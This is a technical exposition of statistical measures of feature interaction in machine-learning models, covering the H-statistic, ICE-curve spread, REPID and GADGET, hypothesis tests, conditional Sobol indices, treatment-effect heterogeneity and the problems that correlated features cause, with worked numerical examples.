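The partial dependence function of W1 is the average prediction at each value of W1, with the other features drawn from their marginal distribution. To estimate it at a value w from a dataset of n rows, one sets W1 to w in every row, leaves the other columns alone, and averages the n predictions:

F1(w) = (1/n) · Σ f(w, the other features of row i)

For a pair, one sets both features and gets F12. The formulas below assume that each function has had its mean subtracted.

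In the running example, f = 2·W1 + W2 + W1·W2 + W1·W2·W3, the partial dependence functions are F1 = 2·W1, F2 = W2 and F12 = 2·W1 + W2 + W1·W2. These equal the conditional expectations from the Sobol decomposition because the features are independent, so fixing some of them does not change the distribution of the rest. When features are dependent, partial dependence functions and conditional expectations can differ, because partial dependence sets W1 to w in every row, which may create combinations that never occur, such as a six-year-old with a driving license.

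If W1 and W2 do not interact, F12 is the sum of F1 and F2. The H-statistic measures how far it departs from that sum:

squared H of W1 and W2 = Σ [F12 − F1 − F2]² / Σ F12²

Both sums run over the rows of the data, and each function takes the row's own feature values. The result is the fraction of the variance of the joint plot that two separate curves cannot reproduce. A second form asks whether W1 interacts with anything at all. Write F-1 for the partial dependence function of all the features except W1:

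squared H of W1 against all others = Σ [f − F1 − F-1]² / Σ f²

When the features are independent, both numerators can be written in terms of the Sobol decomposition. F1 and F2 equal its parts f1 and f2, and F12 equals f1 + f2 + f12, so the subtraction leaves f12. The average square of f12 is its variance, which is the numerator of the pure interaction index. In the one-against-all form, subtracting F1 removes the part that depends on W1 alone, and subtracting F-1 removes every part without W1. This leaves the sum of all interactions that contain W1, so the squared statistic equals the total index of W1 minus its first-order index.

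| Features tested | Average of numerator | Average of denominator | Squared H |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 and W2 | 1 | 6 | 1/6 |
| W1 and W3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| W2 and W3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| W1 against all others | 2 | 7 | 2/7 |
| W2 against all others | 2 | 7 | 2/7 |
| W3 against all others | 1 | 7 | 1/7 |

The pair W1 and W3 scores 0 because F13 averages over W2, which cancels the three-way term and leaves only 2·W1. The pair's pure interaction index is 0 for the same reason, but its total interaction index is 1/7.

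Friedman and Popescu also define a statistic for three features, which subtracts the functions of the pairs and adds back those of the single features. It equals 1/7 in the example, but the procedure they recommend would not lead the analyst to compute it. The analyst first finds the features with a high one-against-all statistic, then uses the pairwise statistic to find their partners, and checks for a three-way interaction when a feature has more than one partner. Here W1 and W2 are partners only with each other, and W3 has no partner. The only sign of the three-way interaction is that W3 scores 1/7 against all others and 0 in both of its pairs, which is possible only if it takes part in an interaction of more than two features.

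Scientists still use the pairwise statistic. *Near-axis quasi-isodynamic database* (2026), a study of magnetic fields for fusion devices, uses it to find design features that interact, but warns that it can mislead when features are very strongly correlated.

### Comparing slices of the joint plot

Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, measure a feature's importance by the standard deviation of its partial dependence plot, since a flat plot suggests that the feature is unimportant. If W1 and W2 do not interact, the importance of W1 should be the same whatever the value of W2.

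To compute their index, one fixes W2 at a single value and takes the standard deviation of the joint function F12 as W1 varies. This is the importance of W1 at that value of W2. One repeats this for every value of W2 and takes the standard deviation of the resulting scores. One then swaps the two features, repeats the calculation, and averages the two results.

In the running example, F12 is 4 or −2 in the slice where W2 is +1, with a standard deviation of 3. In the slice where W2 is −1, it is 0 or −2, with a standard deviation of 1. These two scores, 3 and 1, have a standard deviation of 1. Slicing the other way gives scores of 2 and 0, which also have a standard deviation of 1, so the index is 1.

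The index can miss an interaction because the spread of a slice does not show its direction. For f = W1·W2, the slices slope in opposite directions but are equally steep. Every score is 1, so the index is 0, even though the function is a pure interaction. Adding 0.5·W1 + 0.5·W2 raises the index to 0.5, and adding W1 + W2 instead raises it to 1, although neither addition changes the interaction.

Greenwell and colleagues compared their index with the H-statistic on a standard benchmark, also due to Friedman. It has ten independent features, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the outcome is

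10·sin(π·W1·W2) + 20·(W3 − 0.5)² + 10·W4 + 5·W5 + noise

Only W1 and W2 interact, and the last five features have no effect. On a boosted-tree model, which adds up many small decision trees, the new index ranked W1 and W2 first. The H-statistic put W8 and W9 at the top together with W7 and W10, none of which appears in the formula, and did not pick out W1 and W2. This was one model fitted to one simulated dataset, so the result shows that such a failure can happen but gives little evidence of how often.

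### Small denominators and correlated features

The denominator almost certainly causes the failure. A fitted model responds slightly to irrelevant features because it fits some of the noise. For two irrelevant features, the joint plot is nearly flat, so the denominator is close to zero and a small ripple can produce a high score. The true pair has only a modest score because most of the variance of 10·sin(π·W1·W2) comes from each feature separately. Its squared H in the true formula is about 0.16, which a noise pair can exceed with a small ripple.

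Friedman and Popescu advised testing only features that matter to the model, and warned that their pairwise statistic can be large even when the interaction has very little influence on the predictions. To find only influential interactions, analysts can divide the statistic's numerator by the variance of f instead. With independent features, this gives the pure interaction index, which is 1/7 rather than 1/6 for W1 and W2 in the running example.

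In *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models*, Inglis, Parnell and Hurley (2021) drop the denominator of H. Their unnormalized H is the square root of the average numerator, in the same units as the prediction. They simulated 1,000 observations from Friedman's benchmark and fitted a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. Both versions of H detected the interaction between W1 and W2. The normalized version also showed many strong interactions among the five irrelevant features, most of which disappeared in the unnormalized version.

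Correlation caused a different error, which the unnormalized H did not fix. Inglis and colleagues replaced W5 with 0.3·W5 + 0.7·W4, giving it a correlation of about 0.92 with W4. The unnormalized H then showed a moderate interaction between W4 and W5, though the outcome is still additive in them. They attribute this to bias in the partial dependence curves, which correlation makes worse. Some bias occurs even without correlation, because a random forest cannot predict values beyond the range of its training outcomes and so pulls extreme predictions toward the middle. They advise looking at the joint plot of any pair with a high score. In a model of cervical cancer risk, for example, the number of past sexually transmitted diseases and the number of sexual partners had a moderate H, but their joint plot was flat.

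Gao and Sun (2026) give more evidence on the denominator in *Beyond Interaction Scores*. On the same boosted-tree models, ranking pairs by the numerator alone instead of squared H raised the share of true interactions among the top 15 pairs from 0.48 to 0.88. A ranking that uses the internal structure of the trees reached 0.87. They also derive when the division reverses the order of two pairs. Squared H is D/(D + M), where D is the interaction variance of a pair and M is the variance of its two separate curves, so the pair with the stronger interaction ranks lower whenever its ratio M/D is higher. For example, in the function 10·W1 + 10·W2 + 3·W1·W2 + 0.01·W3·W4, with features that are +1 or −1, squared H is 0.04 for W1 and W2 and 1 for W3 and W4, although the first interaction has 90,000 times the variance of the second.

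The unnormalized version seems the better default for ranking pairs within a model. However, a value of 2 is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the predictions. Dividing every pair's value by the same Var(f) solves this without changing the ranking.

Every version of H is also slow to compute. Evaluating the joint function takes n predictions for each of n rows, or n² for each pair of features. Inglis and colleagues needed 79 seconds on a laptop for a random forest with 17 features, even though they used only 20 rows.

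### The spread of individual curves

Partial dependence hides interactions because it averages predictions over the other features. The alternative is to compute a separate curve for each row of the data by varying W1 and holding the rest of the row fixed. Goldstein and colleagues named these individual conditional expectation curves in 2015. The average of these curves is the partial dependence function.

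If W1 does not interact with any other feature, the curves are parallel, since the other features only shift them up or down. Subtracting each curve's mean removes these shifts. The spread of the centered curves is their variance at each value of W1, averaged over those values. It is zero when the curves are parallel.

In the running example, the centered curve of W1 is a straight line through zero with slope 2 + W2 + W2·W3:

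| W2 | W3 | Slope of the curve for W1 |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 4 |
| +1 | −1 | 2 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 |

The slopes average 2, which is the slope of F1, and their variance is 2. Because W1² is always 1, the spread is also 2, the same as the numerator of the one-against-all statistic. The two match because a centered curve contains the effect of W1 alone and all the interactions with W1. The effect of W1 alone is the same for every row, so only the interactions contribute to the spread.

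The spread also detects W3, whose partial dependence function is flat. Its individual curves have a spread of 1.

### Regions where the curves agree

The spread shows that a feature interacts, but not which features it interacts with. *REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022) finds them by dividing the rows into groups with similar curves. For a chosen feature, the method tries every way of splitting the data in two at a threshold of another feature, and keeps the split that leaves the least spread within the two groups. It then splits each group in the same way, and stops when further splits reduce the spread too little. The splits form a decision tree whose final regions each have their own partial dependence curve. The interaction importance of another feature is the fraction of the original spread removed by all the splits on that feature.

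In the running example, splitting on W2 separates the slopes for W1 into 4 and 2 on one side and 0 and 2 on the other, and the spread falls from 2 to 1. Splitting on W3 gives 4 and 0 on one side and 2 and 2 on the other, which leaves the average spread at 2. The tree therefore splits on W2 first. A second split on W3 within each half removes the remaining spread. W2 and W3 each get an importance of 1/2, so REPID detects the interaction between W1 and W3, for which the pairwise H-statistic is 0.

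The search would have more trouble starting from W3. The curves for W3 have slope W1·W2, and a split on W1 or W2 alone leaves equal numbers of rising and falling curves on each side. No single split reduces the spread, so a search that looks one step ahead finds no improvement from the first split, although two splits together would remove the spread entirely. Decision trees in general have this problem.

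Herbinger and colleagues demonstrated the method using 500 simulated observations and a random forest. In their function, the slope of W2 rises by 16 when a binary feature W3 is 0 and by 8 when W1 is positive. The tree split first on W3, with an importance of 0.835, and then on W1, with 0.14, close to the formula's exact values of 0.80 and 0.20. Together these splits removed 97.5% of the spread. They also examined how a random forest used age to predict survival on the Titanic. The largest importances were 0.28 for sex, 0.17 for passenger class and 0.13 for fare. The predicted chance of survival fell steeply between childhood and the twenties for male passengers in second and third class, but stayed high at all ages for female passengers in first and second class.

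A tree for one feature generally has different regions from a tree for another, which makes a model with many features hard to summarize. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) introduced GADGET in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*. GADGET finds one set of regions for several features by minimizing the sum of their spreads, and REPID is the special case with one feature of interest. In the running example, the spreads of W1, W2 and W3 are 2, 2 and 1, which sum to 5. Splitting on W2 reduces the total to 2, and splitting both halves on W1 reduces it to 0. Treating all three features together also resolves the interaction that REPID could not find from W3 alone.

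GADGET also works with other kinds of curve, provided the effect assigned to a feature in each row contains only that feature's own contribution and its interactions. Centered individual curves meet this condition, but uncentered ones don't because they also contain the effects of other features. The local effects behind accumulated local effects plots meet it too. These plots add up small changes in the prediction, using only rows near each value of the feature. Using nearby rows matters when features are correlated, because individual curves, like partial dependence, require predictions for unrealistic combinations of feature values.

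### REPID compared with other measures

To compare REPID with its rivals, Herbinger and colleagues simulated four features between −1 and 1 and the function

W1 + W2 + W3 + W4 + W1·W2 + W2·W3 + W1·W3 + W1·W2·W3

They fitted a linear model with the correct terms to 1,000 observations, repeated this 30 times, and measured how strongly W2 interacts with each other feature. The rivals were the H-statistic, Greenwell's index and an index based on SHAP interaction values, which split each prediction among pairs of features. All four methods correctly rated W1 and W3 equal. The ratings diverged after small changes to the setup:

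| Method | Coefficient of W1 alone cut to 0.1 | Correlation of W1 and W2 raised to about 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| H-statistic | W1 rated higher | W1 rated lower |
| Greenwell's index | W1 rated lower | no effect |
| SHAP interaction index | no effect | W1 rated higher |
| REPID | no effect | no effect |

Neither change alters the interaction terms, and H in the first column changes as the formula predicts. With independent features, the squared H of W1 and W2 rises from 0.14 to 0.25 because the numerator stays the same while the denominator shrinks. In another setting, where the separate effects were small, H was close to 1 for both W1 and W3, although W2 interacted twice as strongly with W1 as with W3.

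In a harder test with ten features, W2 interacted nonlinearly with five of them. REPID identified exactly those five, both for an additive model with the right interaction terms and for boosted trees. With the additive model, the H-statistic missed one of the five in most of the 30 runs, probably because that feature had a large effect of its own.

These tests favor REPID somewhat. Its inventors designed them, and the models could use only the interactions that were actually present, so predictions for unrealistic combinations of feature values did little harm. With a flexible model and strong correlation, the individual curves may be wrong, which the later work on GADGET lists as a limitation of REPID. Correlation among the features used for splitting can also affect the result. The comparison does show that H and Greenwell's index change with the separate effects of the features, which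 also follows from their formulas.

### Newer uses of the spread

In 2026 the spread became a component of other methods. *SAILS* (2026) divides a feature's range into intervals and, within each, fits a simple additive model that predicts the feature's local effect from the other features. Only interactions can make the effect vary while the feature itself is fixed, so the fitted curves show which features interact with it and how. The method then classifies each interaction as linear, separable into a product, or neither, and chooses a plot to match.

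*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) uses the spread to build a model instead of explaining one. The model, CALM, adds up one curve for each feature, and a feature can have different curves in different regions. In a model of bike rentals, the hour of the day has one curve for working days, with peaks at commuting times, and another for days off, with a broad peak around midday. To find the regions, the training procedure fits boosted trees and applies GADGET's measure of spread to them, with a separate tree for each feature, as in REPID. On 24 datasets, CALM was never less accurate than an additive model with one curve per feature, but on 11 it was less accurate than a model with explicit terms for pairs of features. The regions were fairly stable. Five refits on overlapping parts of the data gave the same decision on whether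 to split a feature for 77% of the features.

### Telling an interaction from noise

All of these measures are positive for almost any fitted model, since a model that fits noise also contains accidental interactions. An observed value therefore needs a reference point, and Friedman and Popescu proposed a bootstrap to provide one. They fit a model without interactions, shuffle its errors among the rows and add them back to its predictions, which gives artificial outcomes with similar noise but no interaction. They repeat this many times, each time fitting the full model to the artificial outcomes and computing H. An H from the real data that is well above the artificial values is evidence of an interaction in the true relationship. The drawback is that the analyst must refit the model for every artificial dataset.

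Gao and Sun's method, LENS, needs only two fits. It trains a second model on separate data and checks whether the pattern of each interaction reappears in the second model. In French motor insurance data, vehicle age and brand had the strongest interaction in the first model, and the second model reproduced 78% of its pattern. The interaction between vehicle age and region ranked fifth, but the second model reproduced only 3% of its pattern. LENS also requires a minimum strength, because two models trained in the same way can share a negligible pattern.

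Welchowski and Edelmann (2024), in *Interaction Difference Hypothesis Test for Prediction Models*, avoid refitting entirely. Their null hypothesis for W1 is that f equals F1 + F-1, up to a constant. Call this sum g. The test examines the difference

Var(f) − Var(g)

which in the running example is 7 − 5 = 2, again the numerator of the one-against-all statistic. To test several features at once, g becomes the sum of their separate partial dependence functions and the joint function of the remaining features.

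The difference between the variances of f and g equals the covariance of f + g and f − g. The test uses this covariance because both variances come from the same rows, which makes their difference awkward to test directly. For each row, the test multiplies the deviations of f + g and f − g from their means. It then divides the average product by its standard error and compares the result with a standard normal distribution. Welchowski and Edelmann recommend using test data, because each training row also influences the model and the partial dependence functions, so the products would not be independent.

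They checked the test on linear models with five features, correlations from 0 to 0.75, and 100 to 300 observations, simulating each setting 1,000 times. At a 5% significance level, the false positive rate stayed near 5% for every correlation. With little or no correlation, power (the chance of detecting a real interaction) reached about 0.8 with at most 200 observations. Stronger correlation reduced power.

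For a more realistic check, they trained random forests on data simulated from 1,000 real credit applications. To create outcomes without interactions, they used forests whose trees could split only once. The false positive rate was again about 5% when the features were independent. When the simulation preserved their dependence, the rate rose slightly above 5% in larger samples for tests of two or three features together. Reaching a power of 0.8 required 200 to 300 observations with independent features and 250 to 400 with dependent ones.

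If a fitted model had no interaction, f − g would be constant and the test statistic would be zero divided by zero, so the test relies on the accidental interactions that fitted models contain. The proof assumes that these shrink quickly enough as the training data grow, which in most cases requires the training set to grow faster than the test set. For a fixed model and a very large test set, the test will reject the null hypothesis for any interaction, however small. A significant result should therefore come with an estimate of the interaction's size.

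A second version of the test compares the squared errors of f and g on real outcomes to check whether the interactions improve the predictions. In a boosted-tree model of Boston house prices, the first version found significant interactions for six of the 13 features. Welchowski and Edelmann report that the mean squared error was 5.46% lower with the interactions of these six than without them.

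## Conditioning on covariates

The measures so far treat the population as a single group. Sometimes an analyst wants to hold the covariates X fixed while the features W1 to WK vary. The question itself may call for this, as when a doctor asks whether two drugs interact in patients of the same age.

Dependence between features is another reason to condition on covariates. Suppose several hospitals assign each of two drugs by a separate coin toss, but hospitals with sicker patients use coins that favor treatment. In the pooled data, patients who get one drug are more likely to get the other, so the features are correlated and the Sobol decomposition no longer applies. It does apply within each hospital, because the features are independent there.

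### Redrawing features within a group

Zhang and Gao extend the measures to covariates by changing where the new feature values come from. Take a random unit, such as a patient, and draw a new W1 and a new W2 from their distributions among units with the same X. Leave X and the other features alone, and compute the double difference D. Then

total interaction index of W1 and W2 given X = E[Var(D | X)] / (4·Var(Y))

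Y is the outcome. For a black-box model, Y is the prediction f, which may now depend on X as well as on the features. For the total index of a feature or set of features, D is replaced by a plain difference between two predictions, and the divisor is 2·Var(Y).

The formula averages the variance of D within each group over the groups. D has mean zero in every group, as it does without covariates, so this average equals the overall variance of D. The index therefore differs from the unconditional one only in the source of the new values.

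The law of total conditional variance leads to a formula without redraws. It is the ordinary law of total variance, applied inside a group:

Var(Y | X) = E[Var(Y | X, W) | X] + Var(E[Y | X, W] | X)

Here W can be any set of features. To get the total index of W1, apply the law to the change in f that comes from redrawing W1, and let W be all the other features. Once X and those features are fixed, the change is the difference between two independent draws from the same distribution. Its mean is zero, so the last term of the law vanishes, and its variance is twice the variance of f. Averaging over X and dividing by 2·Var(Y) gives

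total index of W1 given X = E[Var(f | -W1, X)] / Var(Y)

The same argument works for any set of features. Inclusion-exclusion holds within each group because the features are independent there, and averaging over the groups gives

total interaction index of W1 and W2 given X = (E[Var(f | -W1, X)] + E[Var(f | -W2, X)] − E[Var(f | -{W1, W2}, X)]) / Var(Y)

This is the earlier formula with X added to everything that stays fixed. It requires three assumptions:

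- No confounding given X: among units with the same X, the feature values a unit happens to have reveal nothing about how it would respond to other values. This fails if doctors choose drugs on the basis of a symptom that X leaves out.
- Independence given X: the features are mutually independent within each group. The next section deals with dependence that no covariate removes.
- Shared additive error: as before, Y is f plus an error that stays the same for a unit whatever values its features take. The error must now be independent of the features given X.

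For a black-box model's predictions, only the independence assumption is in doubt. The other two hold because X and the features fully determine the prediction. For real outcomes, Zhang and Gao suggest comparing the residuals at different feature values. Similar residuals support the assumption of additive error, but they cannot show that a patient would have had the same error under another treatment, because nobody observes the same patient's outcome under both treatments.

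Zhang and Janson (2020), in *Floodgate*, express the numerator of the total index as the increase in the smallest achievable mean squared error when predicting without W1 but with all the other variables. Their method needs the distribution of a feature given the remaining variables. They say it can come from an experiment that randomized the feature, a trusted model of the subject such as a microbiome simulator, or a large dataset that lacks outcomes.

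### A case where conditioning changes the answer

Let f = W1·W2, where the features W1 and W2 each take the value +1 or −1. The covariate X is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Given X, the features are independent and each has mean 0.5·X, so each equals X with probability 3/4.

D is 4 or −4 when both features change, and 0 otherwise. A redraw within the group changes a feature with probability 2 · 0.75 · 0.25 = 0.375, so both change about 14% of the time and the average of D² is 2.25. The mean of f is 0.25, so its variance is 1 − 0.0625 = 0.9375. The index is 2.25/(4 · 0.9375) = 0.6.

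An analyst who ignores X might draw all old and new values from the marginal distributions, under which each feature is a fair coin flip. Both features then change 25% of the time, the average of D² is 4 and the variance of f is 1, so the index is 1. The function and the double difference for any given change remain the same.

The other 0.4 has become effects of single features. When X is +1, W2 averages 0.5, so raising W1 from −1 to +1 raises the prediction by 1 on average. When X is −1, W2 averages −0.5, and the same change lowers the prediction by 1. W1 therefore has an effect of its own in each group, although these effects cancel in the population as a whole. To see the sizes, write each feature as its group mean plus a deviation, W1 = 0.5·X + V1 and W2 = 0.5·X + V2, and multiply out:

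f = 0.25 + 0.5·X·V1 + 0.5·X·V2 + V1·V2

| Part of f within a group | Variance | Share of Var(f) |
|---|---|---|
| W1 alone, 0.5·X·V1 | 0.1875 | 0.2 |
| W2 alone, 0.5·X·V2 | 0.1875 | 0.2 |
| Interaction, V1·V2 | 0.5625 | 0.6 |

None of the 0.4 belongs to X by itself, since the average prediction is 0.25 in both groups.

Each value is correct for a different population. The value of 1 describes a hypothetical population in which the features are independent fair coin flips, and 0.6 describes variation among units with the same X. For a doctor comparing patients of the same age, 0.6 is the relevant value.

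The choice of covariates can change the index substantially. If each feature has mean r·X instead of 0.5·X, the index is (1 − r²)/(1 + r²), which is 1 when r is 0, 0.6 when r is 0.5, and 0.10 when r is 0.9. As X comes closer to determining the features, redrawing them within a group changes them less, and the index falls toward 0 even though the model still multiplies the two features. A low value can therefore mean that the analyst has conditioned on near copies of the features.

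### Interaction profiles

In the running example, f = 2·W1 + W2 + W1·W2 + W1·W2·W3, let W3 be the covariate. As an earlier section showed, the interaction of W1 and W2 has variance 4 when W3 is +1 and 0 when W3 is −1. The average is 2, so the index is 2/7, the same as without conditioning. The two match because W3 is independent of the other features, so redrawing within a group is the same as redrawing from the whole population.

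The pure interaction index does change, from 1/7 to 2/7, because within a group there is no W3 left to average over.

The interaction variances for each value of X form a profile, which is a curve if X is continuous. Here the profile has the values 4 and 0, so half of the population has a strong interaction and the other half has none. Reporting only the average of 2 would wrongly suggest a moderate interaction everywhere. If W3 were the sex of a patient and the features were two drugs, a warning about the combination would apply to only one sex. REPID and GADGET search for such groups, whereas here the analyst chooses them in advance.

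A profile can also use shares of the variance. *Analytical Extraction of Conditional Sobol' Indices via Basis Decomposition* (2026) computes them from a polynomial approximation of a simulator whose coefficients are functions of the covariates. Squaring and adding the coefficients gives the indices at any value of X without running the simulator again. The running example has this form, with coefficients 2, 1 and 1 + W3 on W1, W2 and W1·W2. When W3 is +1, the squares are 4, 1 and 4, so the interaction makes up 4/9 of the variance in that group. When W3 is −1, the interaction's coefficient is 0, so its share is 0. *Analytical Extraction of Conditional Aleatory Sensitivities Across Epistemic Space* (2026) applies the same idea when X stands for quantities that engineers do not know exactly and the features vary by chance. The profile then shows how much the ranking of the features depends on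 those quantities.

Averaging these shares gives 2/9. This is less than 2/7, the ratio of the averages, because the group with the interaction also has the larger variance, 9 against 5. *Efficient computation of Sobol' indices for stochastic models* (2016) deals with a similar choice for simulators that contain randomness of their own. It computes the indices for each state of that randomness and then summarizes their distribution. The alternative is to average out the randomness first and then compute the indices of the averaged output. In the running example, averaging out W3 leaves 2·W1 + W2 + W1·W2, where the interaction's share is 1/6. An analyst could defend 17%, 22% or 29% as the interaction share, so analysts need to state the order of the steps when they publish a figure.

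A profile of variances still does not show the direction of an interaction. If √2·W1·W2·W3 replaces the last two terms of the example, the interaction variance is 2 in both groups and the index is still 2/7. The profile is flat even though W2 strengthens the effect of W1 in one group and weakens it in the other. A plot of the average double difference for a fixed change, from −1 to +1 in both features, shows this reversal. The average double difference is about 5.7 in one group and −5.7 in the other, compared with 8 and 0 in the original example.

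### Effects of the covariate and the choice of denominator

With X fixed, differences between group means add nothing to the numerator of any index, but they still add to Var(Y). By the law of total variance, Var(Y) is the variance of the group means plus the average variance within groups. If the group means differ, even the total index of all the features together is therefore less than 1.

Interactions between X and a feature count as effects of that feature. In the blood pressure example from the first section, a salty diet adds ten points for old patients and two for young ones. Suppose half of the patients are old and half of each age group eats a salty diet. The variance due to salt is 25 among the old and 1 among the young, for an average of 13. The average effect of six points contributes 9 of this, and the interaction of salt with age contributes the other 4. The total index of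 salt given age includes all 13, and no interaction index given age includes the 4 from the interaction of salt with age.

The next table replaces W3 with X in the running example and adds terms in X. "Share of total" is the interaction variance of W1 and W2 divided by Var(f), and "share within groups" is the same variance divided by E[Var(f | X)].

| Function | Variance between groups | Average variance within groups | Interaction variance | Share of total | Share within groups |
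|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0 | 7 | 2 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| With 3·X added | 9 | 7 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| With X·W1 added | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Adding 3·X shifts all predictions in a group by the same amount. This doesn't change the behavior of W1 and W2, but it cuts the share of the total by more than half. Someone who conditions on X because only differences within groups matter would probably prefer a measure unaffected by this shift.

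Zhang and Gao divide by the total variance, and Zhang and Janson offer the same scaling for readers who want a unitless number. This puts the features and X on one scale, so readers can easily compare an interaction's share of 0.13 with the 9/16 of the variance that lies between the groups.

*A simple measure of conditional dependence* (Azadkia and Chatterjee, 2019) divides by the variance within groups instead. For an outcome with two possible values, its coefficient is the partial R², the fraction of the variation unexplained by X that the features explain. For other outcomes, the coefficient is a weighted average of the partial R² values from splitting Y at every possible threshold. It measures all dependence on the features rather than interaction alone, but the same denominator works equally well for an interaction index.

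The within-group ratio can make a tiny interaction look large when X explains nearly all of the variance. In the function 10·X + 0.1·W1·W2, with independent fair-coin features, the interaction accounts for all of the variance within groups but only 0.01% of the total. The H-statistic has the same problem when its denominator is small. If X completely determines the outcome, the within-group ratio is zero divided by zero. Azadkia and Chatterjee argue that no measure could give a sensible answer in this case, because an outcome that is constant within each group is both independent of the features and perfectly predictable from them.

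An analyst who reports the ratio of the two denominators, E[Var(Y | X)]/Var(Y), along with either share lets readers calculate the other. When the ratio is close to zero, the share within groups describes very little of the variation in Y.

### The variance of conditional treatment effects

Conditioning on age moved the interaction of salt and age out of sight. Medical researchers often want exactly this kind of interaction, because it shows which patients a treatment helps. Let W1 be a treatment that a person either gets or does not get. The conditional treatment effect is the average effect among people with the same covariates:

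τ(X) = E[outcome with treatment − outcome without treatment | X]

*Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) compares summaries of treatment effects by which differences between people they keep. The overall average effect keeps none. Averages for chosen groups keep the differences between those groups, and τ(X), the average effect given the measured covariates X, keeps every difference that those covariates can explain.

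The variance of τ(X) summarizes these differences in one number, which is zero only if the average effect is the same at all covariate values. Yu (2026), in *A Variance-Based Test for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, therefore tests this number instead of a long list of coefficients, because testing the whole list would reduce statistical power. In data from the NSW job training program, the test detected differences in the effect that traditional nonparametric tests missed.

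For salt, τ is 10 for old patients and 2 for young ones, so its variance is 16 and its standard deviation is 4 points. The total interaction index of treatment and covariates has nearly the same numerator. Suppose a researcher assigns the treatment at random with probability p, regardless of X. If one redraws the treatment and all the covariates, the double difference is

D = (new W1 − old W1) · (τ(new X) − τ(old X))

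The average square of the first factor is 2·p·(1 − p), and the average square of the second is 2·Var(τ(X)). Multiplying them and dividing by 4 gives p·(1 − p)·Var(τ(X)). With p = 1/2 and Var(τ(X)) = 16, the result is 4, which is the part of the salt variance that came from the interaction with age. Var(τ(X)) does not depend on p, so we can use it to compare two trials of the same drug in similar patients even if the trials treated different fractions of their patients.

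Hines, Diaz-Ordaz and Vansteelandt (2022), in *Variable importance measures for heterogeneous causal effects*, measure how much a set of covariates contributes to the variation by how much the variance of the conditional effect falls when the set is left out. This reduction is the numerator of a total index with τ in place of f. In the running example, with W1 as the treatment, switching W1 from −1 to +1 changes the prediction by 4 + 2·W2 + 2·W2·W3, which has variance 8. Without W3, the best available description of the effect is 4 + 2·W2, with variance 4, so W3 accounts for half of the variation. Without W2, only the constant 4 remains, so W2 accounts for all of it.

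Hines and colleagues also consider the reverse, keeping a single covariate and dropping the rest. W2 alone then explains half of the variation and W3 alone explains none, because W3 matters only in combination with W2. The two approaches can also give different results when covariates are correlated. In one of their simulations, a covariate that played no part in the treatment effect scored 0 when they dropped it, but 0.25 out of a total variance of 8 when they kept only that covariate, because it was correlated with one that did matter.

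They divide these amounts by the variance of τ(X) to turn them into shares. Dividing by the variance of the outcome would mix in differences between people that are unrelated to treatment. The variance of the individual effects would be a natural alternative, but estimating it requires strong assumptions because researchers observe each person's outcome either with the treatment or without it. *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) suggests that such importance measures can help researchers decide whether a covariate is worth measuring in future patients.

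The division is risky when the effect hardly varies. Hines and colleagues analyzed 1,083 HIV patients from a randomized trial, 522 of whom took zidovudine and didanosine while the others took didanosine alone. The outcome was the count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, after about 20 weeks. The combination raised the count by about 28 cells per cubic millimeter on average. When they used the same data to fit and evaluate the models, the standard deviation of the conditional effect was 56 to 60 cells, and its variance was clearly above zero. With separate data for the two steps, the standard deviation fell to about 35 cells, and the confidence intervals for the variance included zero. All their methods ranked the initial CD4 count and homosexual activity among the most important of 12 covariates. The ranking means little if the effect is nearly the same for everyone, which they warn is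 a real possibility in these data.

Even when Var(τ(X)) is estimated accurately, it does not measure how treatment effects differ among people with the same covariates. *A Fundamental Measure of Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (Levy, van der Laan and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a treatment that lowers survival by 30 percentage points among men and raises it by 70 among women. With equal numbers of each, the average effect is 0.2 and the variance of the conditional effects is 0.25. Suppose that 60% of men survive without the treatment and 30% survive with it. The treatment may have killed 30% of the men and saved none, or killed 50% and saved 20%. The trial results and the variance of the conditional effects would be the same in both cases.

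*Can the potential benefit of individualizing treatment be assessed* (2022) uses the law of total variance to write the variance of individual effects as the variance of the group averages plus the average variance within groups. Trial data reveal the group averages but only bound the variation within groups. Levy and colleagues and Hines and colleagues call Var(τ(X)) the variance of the treatment effect, while *Estimating Aleatoric Uncertainty in the Causal Treatment Effect* (2026) uses the same name for the variance of individual effects, which is at least as large.

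If outcomes vary more around their conditional means among treated people than among untreated people, the treatment cannot have the same effect on everyone, even if τ(X) is flat. *Assumption-Lean Differential Variance Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection* (2025) builds a test on this difference. A positive result when τ(X) is flat suggests that the effect depends on unmeasured covariates. A difference of zero does not prove that the effect is uniform, because the treatment may help some people and harm others without changing the overall spread.

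## Features that depend on one another

Every formula so far requires features to be independent, at least among units with the same covariates. Many real features are not independent. Bigger houses have more rooms, for example, and an analyst may have no covariate that explains the relationship. With such features, the conditional-variance formulas can indicate an interaction in a model that has none.

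### An additive model that seems to interact

Let f = W1 + W2, where both features are standard normal (mean 0 and variance 1) with correlation 0.5. The variance of f is 1 + 1 + 2·0.5 = 3. For someone who knows W2, only W1 can still vary, and it varies less than before because W2 carries information about it. Its variance falls from 1 to 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. The total index of W1 is therefore 0.75/3 = 0.25, and by symmetry so is that of W2. The total index of the pair is 1. The formula for the total interaction index then gives

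0.25 + 0.25 − 1 = −0.5

A share of variance cannot be negative, and the true interaction is zero. With correlation −0.5 the error has the opposite sign:

| Correlation | Var(f) | Variance left after learning one feature | Total index of each feature | Formula for the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

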